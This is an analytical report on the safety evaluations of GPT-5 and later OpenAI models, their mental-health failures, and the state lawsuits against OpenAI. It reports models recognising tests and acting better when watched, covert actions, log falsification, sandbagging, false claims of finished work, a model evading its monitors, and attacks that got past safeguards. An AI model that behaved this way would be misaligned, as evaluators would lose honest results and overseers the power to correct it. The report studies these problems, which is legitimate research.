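In nearly half the runs, the model considered how someone would grade it. This doesn't mean that it behaved well to get a good grade, since a programmer may also wonder what the hidden tests check while honestly trying to solve the problem. But the result wouldn't distinguish an honest model from one that has worked out that the grader rewards honesty, because both would file the correct report. They would behave differently only where the second model believed nobody was checking.

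Even with the correlation withdrawn, Apollo Research could not rule out that GPT-5 behaved better in its tests than it would elsewhere. Apollo could count only the awareness that the model put into words, and a model may respond to signs of a test without mentioning them, so the absence of a correlation within environments is weak evidence that awareness had no effect. Apollo proposed changing how realistic the scenarios looked, or inserting and removing thoughts about testing in the model's reasoning.

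OpenAI and Apollo used the second of these methods on o3 in the study they published on 17 September 2025. Covert actions became more common when they removed the model's reasoning about being evaluated, and rarer when they inserted it. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the awareness themselves. The study shows the effect only in o3, GPT-5's direct predecessor, but that is still a good reason to expect something similar in GPT-5.

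The main purpose of the study was to reduce scheming. According to OpenAI, the researchers trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to read a short set of principles and reason about them before acting. The principles forbid covert action and require the model to report violations. If the model cannot follow the principles, it must refuse and raise the problem openly. OpenAI and Apollo hoped a model that reasoned from principles would apply them in unfamiliar situations, so they tested the models on scenarios that different researchers had built independently.

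| Test | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Covert actions, o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| Covert actions, o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Deception in realistic chat conversations | 31.4% | 14.2% |

Covert actions fell about thirtyfold in the scheming tests, while deception in realistic conversations fell by only half. The two measures use different methods, so the gap does not directly prove that the training worked better in tests than in real use. But the training made the models more aware of being tested, and this awareness by itself reduced covert actions, so part of the thirtyfold drop may come from the models recognizing tests more often. OpenAI acknowledged this possibility and said it did not fully understand why the improvement in chat was smaller.

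### Where the reasoning about graders comes from

In March 2026, OpenAI traced this kind of reasoning through o3's training. It called the behaviour "metagaming", meaning that a model thinks about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it as well as about the situation in the prompt. The share of alignment tests that o3 recognised as such rose from 2% to 20.6% during the reinforcement learning that improves a model's abilities, before any safety training. OpenAI had not trained it on such tests at that stage. Newer models showed similar increases in metagaming.

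In Log Falsification, the share of runs with metagaming increased while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning does not explain the change. The model seems to have learned that thinking about graders is useful, which makes sense if graders decide its reward. By the end of this stage, it sometimes used words such as "watchers" or "scoreboard" for whoever was judging it, which OpenAI's researchers discovered only by reading many transcripts by hand. It also used "Redwood", an AI safety organisation's name, for almost anything to do with safety or testing. The wrong guesses METR noticed about who was testing GPT-5 may therefore have come more from how the model used words than from a failure to recognise a test.

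OpenAI also compared o3 late in this stage with the version it released.

| Environment | Metagaming, before and after | Misaligned actions, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log Falsification | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Sandbagging without a stated goal | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| Impossible Coding Task | 62.1% → 58.3% | – |

Before its safety training, o3 falsified the log about as often as the helpful-only version of gpt-5-thinking did. This makes it more likely that safety training, rather than a natural tendency to be honest, explains the released models' good results on this test. However, sandbagging was more common in the released o3 than before this training. OpenAI could not tell whether the model had learned to be honest in Log Falsification for the right reasons or had just stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader.

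Metagaming was far rarer in real use than in Apollo's tests. OpenAI found and confirmed it in about 0.03% of ChatGPT's answers in one sample, and the model didn't recognise its actual situation in any of those cases. That figure comes from a different model and a stricter procedure than Apollo's 48%, but the gap is too large for those differences to explain fully, so Apollo's scenarios must also look much more like tests than ordinary conversations do.

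The 2.1% from OpenAI's monitor comes from conversations that resemble everyday use, so GPT-5's suspicion that it was being tested probably did little to lower the figure. But these conversations rarely give a model a reason to deceive an auditor or protect itself. Apollo's scenarios do, though the model's suspicion casts doubt on their results. GPT-5's honesty was therefore much better established in everyday use than in rare, high-stakes situations.

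### How readable GPT-5's reasoning was

OpenAI's monitor and much of Apollo's and METR's work depended on the model's chain of thought. On 24 April 2026, ten weeks after retiring the GPT-5 models from ChatGPT, OpenAI added two sets of results on this subject to the GPT-5 system card. These results can help people interpret the August tests, but they came too late to influence the release.

OpenAI first measured monitorability, or how well a monitor can infer important facts about a model's behaviour from its reasoning. The set contains 13 tests in 24 environments. In one, for example, the monitor has to tell whether a patient's own guess at a diagnosis influenced the model's medical answer. The score combines the share of positive cases the monitor catches with the share of negative cases it correctly clears:

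score = true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor that flagged 80% of positive cases and cleared 90% of negative ones would score 0.72. A monitor that flagged every case would score zero, because it would clear none of the negative ones.

On average, gpt-5-thinking was easier to monitor than o3. This partly resolves the doubt about OpenAI's August comparison, since the monitor is unlikely to have flagged fewer GPT-5 responses merely because the model's reasoning was less revealing. Monitors with access to the reasoning did substantially better than those given only actions and final answers. However, OpenAI used gpt-5-thinking as the monitor, and the same reasoning might be easier or harder for another model to interpret.

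OpenAI also measured controllability, or how well a model can follow instructions about the form of its reasoning, such as avoiding certain words or writing only in lower case. A low score is desirable because a model that cannot shape its reasoning on request would probably struggle to hide something in it. The score for gpt-5-thinking was low and similar to o3's. This supports METR's decision to treat the model's reasoning as useful evidence and is consistent with OpenAI's assurance that it had not directly trained the model to hide bad intentions. The evidence is indirect, though, because a model can leave something out of its reasoning without controlling the wording.

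### Awareness and readability in later models

Apollo continued to test OpenAI's models before release. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists its main findings for each model, which are broadly reassuring up to July 2026. Apollo considered GPT-5.2 comparable to other leading models and unlikely to be capable of catastrophic harm through scheming. It reported low rates of covert deception, sandbagging and sabotage for GPT-5.4, and no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming for GPT-5.6 Sol. But GPT-5.3-Codex scored almost perfectly on tests of its ability to sabotage AI research and did better than people. Reassurance about the newer models therefore depends more on whether they are unwilling to deceive than on whether they are unable to, so it is more important to know whether they recognise the tests.

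Apollo found that GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model not to sandbag in any of the tests that tempt a model to hide its abilities for later. In a related test, however, its reasoning clearly showed awareness of an alignment test in 52% of the runs that gave it a reason to sandbag, and in none of the runs that did not. The model had evidently learned to recognise the temptation as a sign of a test. It also falsely claimed to have completed an impossible programming task in 29% of runs, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4.

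OpenAI found slightly more metagaming in GPT-5.6 Sol than in GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. OpenAI and Apollo define their measures differently and use different tests, so these results and Apollo's 14% for GPT-5 do not form a reliable trend.

OpenAI now treats heavy metagaming as a defect in the test. In July 2026, it compared such metagaming to contamination, in which a model has already seen a test in training. OpenAI also began to rely more on simulated deployment, in which it takes past conversations and has the new model write the last answer again. Metagaming almost disappeared under these conditions. The method predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would misrepresent whether it had completed its work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. However, simulated deployment cannot supply dangerous situations that have never come up in past conversations.

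Reading the model's reasoning has also become a less dependable way to detect deception. In tests of reasoning about 5,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), GPT-5.6 Sol followed instructions about the form of its reasoning 1.3% of the time, up from 0.4% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra controlled its reasoning better than Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When told to evade its monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes evaded them during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid coded messages in ordinary-looking text, and Astra behaved better than Sol in most alignment tests.

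According to Transformer, Astra also expressed much more awareness of being tested than Sol did, and its true awareness may be higher still because it puts less of its thinking into words. Apollo concluded that, given this level of awareness, the low rates of misbehaviour it found in Astra were not "substantial evidence" about whether the model was aligned.

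## Tests of everyday harms and the mental-health tests that came after launch

METR and Apollo Research tested gpt-5-thinking. They did not test gpt-5-main, the fast model that replaced GPT-4o and answered most questions in ChatGPT. Almost all public evidence about gpt-5-main comes from OpenAI's own tests for everyday problems, such as abusive content, flattery, factual errors and bad health advice.

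### Requests that break the content policy

OpenAI used two sets of prompts that ask for content its policies forbid. Recent models scored close to perfect on the older set, so it could no longer show small changes, and OpenAI planned to stop publishing it. The newer set, Production Benchmarks, contains difficult multi-turn conversations in several languages that resemble real ChatGPT traffic. Another language model grades the answers, and the score is again not_unsafe, the share of answers that do not break the policy.

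On the newer set, gpt-5-thinking generally matched or beat o3. The results for gpt-5-main were mixed.

| Category | gpt-5-main compared with GPT-4o | OpenAI's explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Illicit advice, violent and non-violent | Significantly better | Safe completions cope better with ambiguous requests |
| Non-violent hate, threatening harassment, sexual content involving minors | Worse, but not significantly | Random variation |
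| Threatening hate | Significantly worse | o4-mini has a similar score (0.724) |
| Sexual exploitation | Significantly worse | Staff read the answers and judged the violations to be of low severity |

The comparison with o4-mini is a weak defence, because gpt-5-main replaced GPT-4o. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), from the same month, gives GPT-4o a score of 0.867 on threatening hate. If gpt-5-main scored about 0.72, it failed about twice as often, in roughly 28% of these conversations rather than 13%. However, the same document gives o4-mini 0.795 instead of 0.724, so the scores are not fully comparable. Lowering GPT-4o's score by the same seven points would mean that gpt-5-main failed only about a third more often.

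The explanation for sexual exploitation is more convincing, because not_unsafe counts a mild violation and a serious one equally. But OpenAI reviewed its own model's answers and published no severity ratings.

OpenAI promised improvements in both categories. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the default model of 15 August with an update released on 3 October. The score for sexual exploitation rose from 0.785 to 0.910, while the score for threatening hate rose only slightly, from 0.780 to 0.791.

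Gpt-5-main also got worse at following the instruction hierarchy, the rule that a model should obey OpenAI's system message over a developer's message, and a developer's message over a user's. In one test, a user tries to extract a secret from the system message. In another, the user tries to make the model say "access granted" when the system message allows it only if a secret condition is met. OpenAI said it would fix the regressions, but neither the October addendum nor the November system card for GPT-5.1 reports new results for these tests. The weakness matters because companies use system and developer messages as a quick safety measure, as OpenAI did that spring when it changed GPT-4o's system prompt to make the model less flattering.

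### Flattery

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in spring 2025 because it made the model too sycophantic, meaning prone to flattery and excessive agreement. For GPT-5, OpenAI scored the model's answers in realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. Such training usually changes a model's behaviour more than a new system prompt does.

On a fixed set of messages likely to provoke flattery, GPT-4o scored 0.145, gpt-5-main 0.052 and gpt-5-thinking 0.040, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, which give different users different models and compare the results, sycophancy was 69% less common with gpt-5-main than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. These live results are valuable because a model trained to lower its sycophancy score could do so without becoming much more candid.

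OpenAI called the live results preliminary and did not publish the underlying rates, so it is unclear how much sycophancy remained. But it compared the new model with the latest GPT-4o, not the version it had withdrawn, which makes the improvement more impressive. The results are some of the best evidence that free users got a safer model in August, because they come from real use of the fast model.

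### Factual errors

OpenAI also tested both main models on prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing switched on. A language model with web access checked the factual claims in each answer.

| Measure | gpt-5-main compared with GPT-4o | gpt-5-thinking compared with o3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of factual claims with an error | 26% lower | 65% lower |
| Share of answers with at least one major error | 44% lower | 78% lower |
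| Wrong answers on SimpleQA, without web access | 47%, down from 52% | 40%, down from 46% |

Human reviewers agreed with the automated checker on 75% of claims. OpenAI examined the disagreements and found that the checker tended to catch more errors than the reviewers did. Even if the checker was wrong fairly often, it was used on both old and new models, so the comparison between them is more reliable than any absolute error rate.

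The improvement was much smaller on SimpleQA, a set of about four thousand short factual questions, so part of the gain in ordinary conversations may come from better use of the web. gpt-5-main answered 46% of the questions correctly and 47% incorrectly, and declined only about 7%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini declined about half.

The 3 October version lost the small gain over GPT-4o on SimpleQA, answering 44% of questions correctly and 52% wrongly, the same as GPT-4o. The update that improved the model's handling of people in distress therefore seems to have come with a slight loss of factual accuracy, at least without web access.

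### Health advice

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of conversations about health, has a difficult subset called HealthBench Hard.

| Model | HealthBench Hard |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.0% |
| gpt-5-main | 25.5% |
| o3 | 31.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 40.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 46.2% |

Both main models improved greatly on their predecessors, but the quality of an answer still depended heavily on which model the router used, because gpt-5-main scored below o3 on the hard cases.

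OpenAI also measured how often the models invented facts, failed to inform the user properly in a possibly urgent situation, or failed to adjust for local conditions such as access to care. It used conversations that at least two physicians had validated. In urgent situations, gpt-5-thinking made over 50 times fewer errors than GPT-4o and over eight times fewer than o3. gpt-5-main made fewer errors of all three kinds than every earlier model, including o3, although it was less helpful than o3 on hard questions.

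Good written advice does not guarantee that a patient benefits. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), part of a lawsuit against OpenAI, cites a randomised study in which laypeople who used AI identified medical conditions no more accurately than they did alone. In one case, two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in similar words, and the AI told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The complaint does not name the model, so the study is not evidence about GPT-5, but it is a reason for caution about tests like HealthBench.

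### What OpenAI had not measured at launch

When OpenAI released GPT-5, the Production Benchmarks already covered suicide and self-harm but had no category for delusions, psychosis, mania or emotional dependence on the chatbot. OpenAI wrote in the system card that such situations were hard to measure, partly because they seemed to be rare, and that it was working with clinicians to "mature" its evaluations. OpenAI published no score for them, although Microsoft had found weaknesses in how gpt-5-thinking responded to some people in distress.

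Less than three weeks later, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) described some of the problems in more detail. The safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could weaken as a conversation went on. ChatGPT might correctly refer someone to a suicide hotline at first, but many messages later give an answer that violated its safety training. The filters that block harmful answers also sometimes underestimated how serious the content was.

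OpenAI gave an example of a danger outside its existing focus on suicide. A person who has not slept for two nights says they are invincible and can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might not recognise the danger and could reinforce the belief by responding with curiosity. OpenAI was preparing an update so that ChatGPT would explain the risks of sleep deprivation and tell the person to rest.

### The tests of October 2025

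The update came on 3 October. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary-care practitioners had helped by writing model answers, rating responses and advising on what the chatbot should do. On 27 October OpenAI published two new tests, which it had also run on the earlier default model of 15 August.

| Test (not_unsafe, higher is better) | 15 August | 3 October |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mental health: signs of delusions, psychosis or mania | 0.273 | 0.926 |
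| Emotional reliance: unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Self-harm, stated intent | 0.874 | 0.933 |
| Self-harm, instructions | 0.805 | 0.890 |

The August model gave an answer that broke OpenAI's policy in 73% of the mental-health conversations and 49% of those about emotional reliance. These results are very poor, but they don't measure how often the model fails in ordinary use, because OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), these are typically very long conversations in which an earlier model has already behaved badly. The August model therefore had to recover from a bad start, which is harder than responding well to a first message.

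Choosing cases this way can also exaggerate the improvement, because a model will score badly on a collection of its own failures and almost any retrained version will do better on them. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the improvements estimated from real traffic are smaller but still large.

| Area | Fall in failures on the hard test | Estimated fall in undesired answers in real traffic |
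| --- | --- | --- |
| Mental health | 90% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 95% | about 80% |

OpenAI also estimated that undesired answers about suicide and self-harm fell by 65% in real traffic. In these estimates, an answer is undesired if it does not fully comply with OpenAI's guidelines, which is a stricter standard than avoiding forbidden content.

The 15 August model differed slightly from the one OpenAI had released eight days earlier. Their scores were within 1.3 percentage points on known jailbreaks and within two points on SimpleQA. The gap was probably larger on threatening hate, where the 15 August model scored 0.780 and OpenAI had described the launch version as similar to o4-mini, which scored 0.724. The 15 August results are therefore only a rough guide to the launch version of gpt-5-main, and they don't apply to gpt-5-thinking.

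GPT-5 already had the weakness when OpenAI released it, but the test on which it scored 0.273 did not exist yet. OpenAI then built the test, retrained the model and released the improved version within two months. No technical obstacle seems to have prevented OpenAI from doing this work before August.

### How many people the problem could affect

OpenAI also estimated what percentage of users show signs of distress in a given week. The third column shows those percentages as numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users. OpenAI had announced on 6 October that ChatGPT had more than that.

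| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people | Share of messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,200,000 | 0.05%, including implicit signs of suicidal thoughts |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1,200,000 | 0.03% |

The groups overlap, so the total is below 3 million. The figures are also very uncertain, as OpenAI acknowledged, because false alarms matter as much here as they did for its deception monitor. If the detector wrongly flagged three in every 10,000 users, for example, false alarms would make up more than 40% of an uncorrected estimate of 0.07%. Missed cases would make the estimate too low. These are also weekly figures, so more people would be affected over a year.

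None of these numbers measures harm caused by ChatGPT. People have psychotic episodes and suicidal thoughts without any chatbot, and some will mention them to a service they use every day. A good answer might help them. But ChatGPT is more plausibly part of the cause of emotional attachment, because the attachment is to ChatGPT itself.

Estimating the harm requires knowing how often the model answered badly and how often a bad answer made things worse. OpenAI published only the relative fall in undesired answers, not the rate before or after the update. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of the 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania received an undesired answer in a given week. That would be 28,000 people, and a 65% reduction would leave about 9,800. At this scale, even a low failure rate affects thousands of vulnerable people, so the rarity of these signs among users was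 a poor reason to expect a small problem.

### Whether GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o

Most users would otherwise have used GPT-4o, so a bad score for GPT-5 does not mean that the switch made them worse off. In August, OpenAI reported less unhealthy emotional reliance with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, and over 25% fewer "non-ideal" responses in mental-health emergencies. Given these results and the large fall in sycophancy, the launch version was probably an improvement. However, OpenAI did not explain how it had measured the 25%, and in October it did not publish GPT-4o's scores on the new tests.

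Clinicians later compared more than 1,800 answers to difficult conversations. They found that the October version of GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o for mental health, 52% fewer for suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer for emotional reliance. These results are not evidence that the August version was also better than GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of answers, so they partly disagreed about what counts as a good response.

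The clinicians' results also show a much smaller improvement than the automated tests. Failures on the automated mental-health test fell by 90% between August and October. If the August model was already better than GPT-4o, the October model's advantage over GPT-4o should have been even larger than that, but the clinicians put the advantage at 39%. They may have judged different conversations or applied a stricter standard than the automated grader. Either way, the score of 0.926 probably overstates how well a clinician would rate the updated model on hard cases.

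OpenAI's models also got better at handling the long conversations that had worried the company in August. In October, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in a new set of challenging long conversations about self-harm and suicide. It did not give a comparable figure for GPT-4o.

### How the tests became standard

OpenAI added mental health and emotional reliance to the standard tests it runs before a release, starting with GPT-5.1 in November 2025. GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse on both than the 3 October version of the fast model, but better than the 15 August version. GPT-5.1 Thinking did better than gpt-5-thinking on mental health and slightly worse on emotional reliance.

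OpenAI also included early results from live A/B tests in this review. These results suggested that GPT-5.1 Instant might be slightly better than its predecessor on mental health and worse on emotional reliance, but both differences were uncertain because bad answers are rare and the trials were small. For GPT-5.1 Thinking, emotional reliance clearly improved in the live tests, contrary to the hard test. OpenAI treats the two methods as complementary because the hard conversations approximate a worst case and the live tests show what happens to actual users.

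OpenAI released both models despite the small declines and said it would investigate further. These tests measure changes but set no minimum score for a release, and neither does the Preparedness Framework for everyday harms. But they make OpenAI much less likely to release a model as weak as the August 2025 one without noticing.

### The state lawsuits of 2026

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first American state to sue OpenAI. It also sued Sam Altman, and alleged that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing that it could encourage suicide, assist violence, reinforce delusions and foster dependence. Less than two weeks later, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported a wider investigation by several states. OpenAI said it was cooperating and took the concerns seriously.

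On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits under their consumer-protection laws. They allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to harm themselves or others, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). They also accuse OpenAI of misleading the public about whether it tests ChatGPT adequately, an accusation directly relevant to the kind of evidence in its system cards.

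OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It said no system can be perfect, but it would keep adding safeguards with experts' help and wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry. In August 2026 it had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections. Fortune notes that all the incidents in the eight suits may predate that version, though the states doubt it is much safer.

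These are allegations, and the best-documented cases concern GPT-4o. The Florida Attorney General says five people named in the complaint used that model, including Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, and Sam Nelson, a teenager who died after allegedly receiving advice on combining drugs. Iowa's petition also draws on earlier suits by parents over a suicide and a drug death, which appear to be the Raine and Nelson cases (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*).

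Florida's complaint lists other incidents without naming a model. Some took place in 2026, after newer models had replaced GPT-5 as the default. The complaint mentions GPT-5 itself as an example of exaggerated marketing, because Altman had promoted it as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* centres on a cyberattack by experimental OpenAI models in July 2026 and has little bearing on GPT-5's everyday behaviour.

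The GPT-4o cases strengthen the argument for replacing that model and weaken any claim that GPT-5 caused the harms the states describe. They also show that OpenAI had reason to test for delusion and dependence before August 2025. ChatGPT allegedly spent weeks persuading Allan Brooks, another of the five, that he had made a world-changing mathematical discovery. Testing only with requests for forbidden content would have missed a conversation like his, because he never asked for any.

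## Did the evidence justify release to everyone at once?

OpenAI published no argument specifically for giving GPT-5 to every ChatGPT user at once. Its Safety Advisory Group concluded more narrowly that the biology safeguards on gpt-5-thinking "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's explanation of this finding in the system card did not mention how many people would use the model.

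The Preparedness Framework does not require OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group to consider how many people will have access to a model. The group has to weigh the model's capability, the possible routes to severe harm, the safeguards, and the risk that other companies' models already pose. The framework lists gradual release as one possible way to show that the people with access can be trusted, but OpenAI did not claim that ChatGPT's users could be trusted. It relied on the safeguards to withhold dangerous help, and on monitoring to catch anyone who got it anyway.

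OpenAI's documents do contain the parts of a broader case for the release:

- GPT-5 added little danger beyond what o3 already posed.
- The safeguards reduced the remaining risk enough.
- Wide use reveals faults, which OpenAI can then correct.

### How much danger GPT-5 added

The tests support the comparison with o3 fairly well, since the two models were about equal in biology and gpt-5-thinking was only somewhat better at hacking.

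However, o3 is a poor standard of safety. OpenAI had released it without a High designation, even though its biology scores were similar to those of the model that later received one. o3 was also mainly for paying users. Matching o3 shows that the risk per user had not grown much, but not that it was low, and far more people were about to get a reasoning model.

The price of a subscription is a small obstacle for someone planning an attack over weeks or months. Anyone willing to pay had been able to use o3 for nearly four months, and free users could already choose "Think Longer". The biology safeguards on gpt-5-thinking were also stronger than those on o3. The August release probably made little difference to what the few people most likely to attempt severe harm could get.

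No known mass-casualty attack involved o3 in those four months, but this is weak evidence of safety. If such attacks happened at random and at a steady rate, nearly four months without one would be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a rate of almost ten a year. The real rate is surely far lower, but the evidence for that comes from the long history of such attacks rather than from o3's short record.

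The relevant comparison for gpt-5-main is GPT-4o, which free users already had. The evidence mostly favours the release, although gpt-5-main did worse than GPT-4o on a few tests and there are no published biology results for it. The claim that GPT-5 added little danger holds up best for gpt-5-main, which answered most questions.

### What "sufficiently minimize" means

OpenAI's strongest claim about biology was that, with the safeguards in place, users "cannot cause severe harm" through the routes in its threat model. That cannot be literally true, since UK AISI had found an attack that evaded every layer of them. OpenAI's argument depends on timing, because misuse would take weeks or months and OpenAI expected to ban users and patch flaws before then.

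Whether they would come soon enough depends on numbers that OpenAI did not publish. Suppose an attacker has the same chance *d* of losing access in each week. The chance of lasting *n* weeks is then

(1 − *d*)^*n*

If the attack takes eight weeks and OpenAI bans 30% of such attackers each week, about 6% avoid a ban long enough to finish, compared with about 66% if it bans 5% a week. If a better model cuts the work to two weeks, 49% finish even at the higher ban rate. These ban rates are invented, but the example shows that "weeks or months" is reassuring only if OpenAI detects attackers quickly.

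The framework lists evidence that could settle this question, including how quickly monitoring staff respond, how long OpenAI takes to patch a newly known jailbreak, and how many accounts a red teamer can open without detection. OpenAI reported none of these three for GPT-5. The framework also requires OpenAI to set an effectiveness threshold for each safeguard, but the system card gives none. The standard "sufficiently minimize" has no number attached, so outsiders cannot tell whether a monitor that caught 83.8% of dangerous content in hard cases passed or failed.

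OpenAI has a partial answer to this objection. Nobody knows how many capable attackers exist, so a precise estimate of the remaining risk would be mostly guesswork. A detailed public report could help those attackers. The people who made the finding had the full version, and UK AISI had seen much of the confidential design. The finding can also be revised, because OpenAI commits in the framework to reviewing the safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working.

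The risk of helping attackers is a good reason to keep the details of the monitor secret. It is a much weaker reason to withhold the typical time between a user's first flagged request and a ban, because the public would learn a lot from that figure and it would probably help an attacker very little.

OpenAI also described several smaller remaining risks and gave a short reason for accepting each:

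| Remaining risk | Why OpenAI accepted it |
| --- | --- |
| Experts disagree about which biology content is dangerous | Its policy was conservative, so refusing harmless questions was the more likely error |
| Users combine harmless-looking answers over several sessions | Novices gained little in its quiz experiment |
| Vetted researchers misuse their special access | It would check their biosafety and security controls |
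| Developers hide their own misuse or that of their customers | Red teaming had validated its system of automatic and manual checks |

The hour-long quiz is weak evidence for a claim about several sessions. The argument about disagreement among experts is reasonable for viruses and other self-replicating agents but weaker for toxins, which the policy's high-risk dual-use category excludes.

### What the framework guarantees

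A month after the release, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, examined the policy behind the sufficiency finding. They graded its clauses by how strongly each binds OpenAI, from allowing an action to requiring it, and found none that requires OpenAI to test for a risk or reduce it. The chief executive can overrule or bypass the safety group, and Coggins and colleagues doubted that the board would constrain him much, since it had tried to hold him to account in 2023 and failed.

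They also compared the framework with 24 categories of AI risk that MIT researchers had compiled. OpenAI prioritises systematic tests in only three. One of the other 21 is overreliance on AI and unsafe use, which is close to the area in which ChatGPT's default model of August 2025 did so badly once OpenAI had a test for it. The framework's narrow scope therefore had practical consequences for GPT-5.

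Other parts of the analysis are less convincing. Coggins and colleagues point out that the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file", but that is true of every voluntary policy, and none could meet their standard for a guarantee. They also conclude that the framework "encourages" the release of models with a Medium capability for severe harm, because OpenAI dropped the labels "low" and "medium". But OpenAI said those labels had played no practical part in its decisions, so dropping them hardly encourages release.

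OpenAI was more cautious in biology with GPT-5 than its framework strictly required, so the analysis does not show that OpenAI made a bad decision in August 2025. But the framework would also have allowed a much less careful release, and the public had to rely on OpenAI's judgement.

### Learning from wide use

OpenAI's general approach, which it calls "iterative deployment", is to release a system, learn from how people use it, and apply the lessons to the next one. It defended this approach in an early 2025 post, *How we think about safety and alignment*, which Mowshowitz quotes in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. OpenAI wrote that it had once expected a sudden jump to world-changing AI, which led it to withhold GPT-2, an early language model, over concerns about malicious use. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems. In OpenAI's view, preparing for a sudden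 jump means treating today's systems with caution "disproportionate to their apparent power".

The history of GPT-5 offers some support for this approach, since OpenAI built its October mental-health tests around cases that its existing models had handled badly. OpenAI also turned observed failures into new tests for a model that worked on long tasks, and reported that improving on these tests made the model behave more safely in production. Laboratory tests alone might have missed many of these faults.

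But users are exposed to a fault until somebody corrects it. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, made a related objection when the post appeared, arguing that it tipped OpenAI towards releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI did the opposite with GPT-5 in biology. Its handling of emotional dependence fits Brundage's description better, because it knew about the problem and released the model without a mature test for it.

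Mowshowitz thought it dangerous to dismiss the GPT-2 delay as silly without understanding exactly why it was a mistake. That is a fair point, because a precaution can be reasonable even if the danger never appears. OpenAI says in a footnote to the framework that new kinds of severe harm may need significant safeguards before anyone has suffered them. Trial and error works for common, reversible faults such as flattery, but it is a bad way to find out whether a model can help someone start an epidemic.

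David Robinson made the broadest version of this criticism in October 2026, when he resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years. He had written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he wrote that OpenAI's trial and error "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures were growing in scale as the systems became more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He also thought OpenAI moved from launch to launch too quickly to take enough care. His alternative was "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning", as quoted by Chen (2026) in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*.

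OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices. It had slowed its work on frontier models in August 2026 because of safety concerns (Albergotti, 2026, *OpenAI needs to hit pause*), but this was after its models had escaped into the real world and hacked outside systems. The slowdown therefore fits the pattern Robinson describes.

Robinson's criticism is about how OpenAI works in general, and one of his examples, the breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, dates from 2026. The criticism is not direct evidence that the GPT-5 tests were wrong. It carries some weight because he knew from the inside how OpenAI produced its safety reports, and the public depends on those reports for most of what it knows about GPT-5.

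Even if OpenAI has to release a model to discover its faults, that doesn't mean it has to release it to everyone at once. OpenAI paused the model for long tasks while only its own staff were using it, so it learned at least some lessons without a public release. How much a smaller release would have protected people depends on the kind of harm.

### How the number of users affects each risk

Everyday harms grow roughly in proportion to the number of messages. A model that gives a harmful answer once in every million messages will give about ten in ten million.

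Deliberate mass harm works differently, because hardly any users would attempt it and fewer still have the necessary skill. What matters is the number of capable attackers, *A*, and each one's chance of success, *q*. If they act independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*A*

Adding hundreds of millions of ordinary users barely changes *A*, but it can raise *q* because more people will look for jailbreaks and publish the ones they find.

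The risk of losing control of a model depends very little on how many people use ChatGPT because, as METR pointed out, a dangerous model could do harm inside the company before its release.

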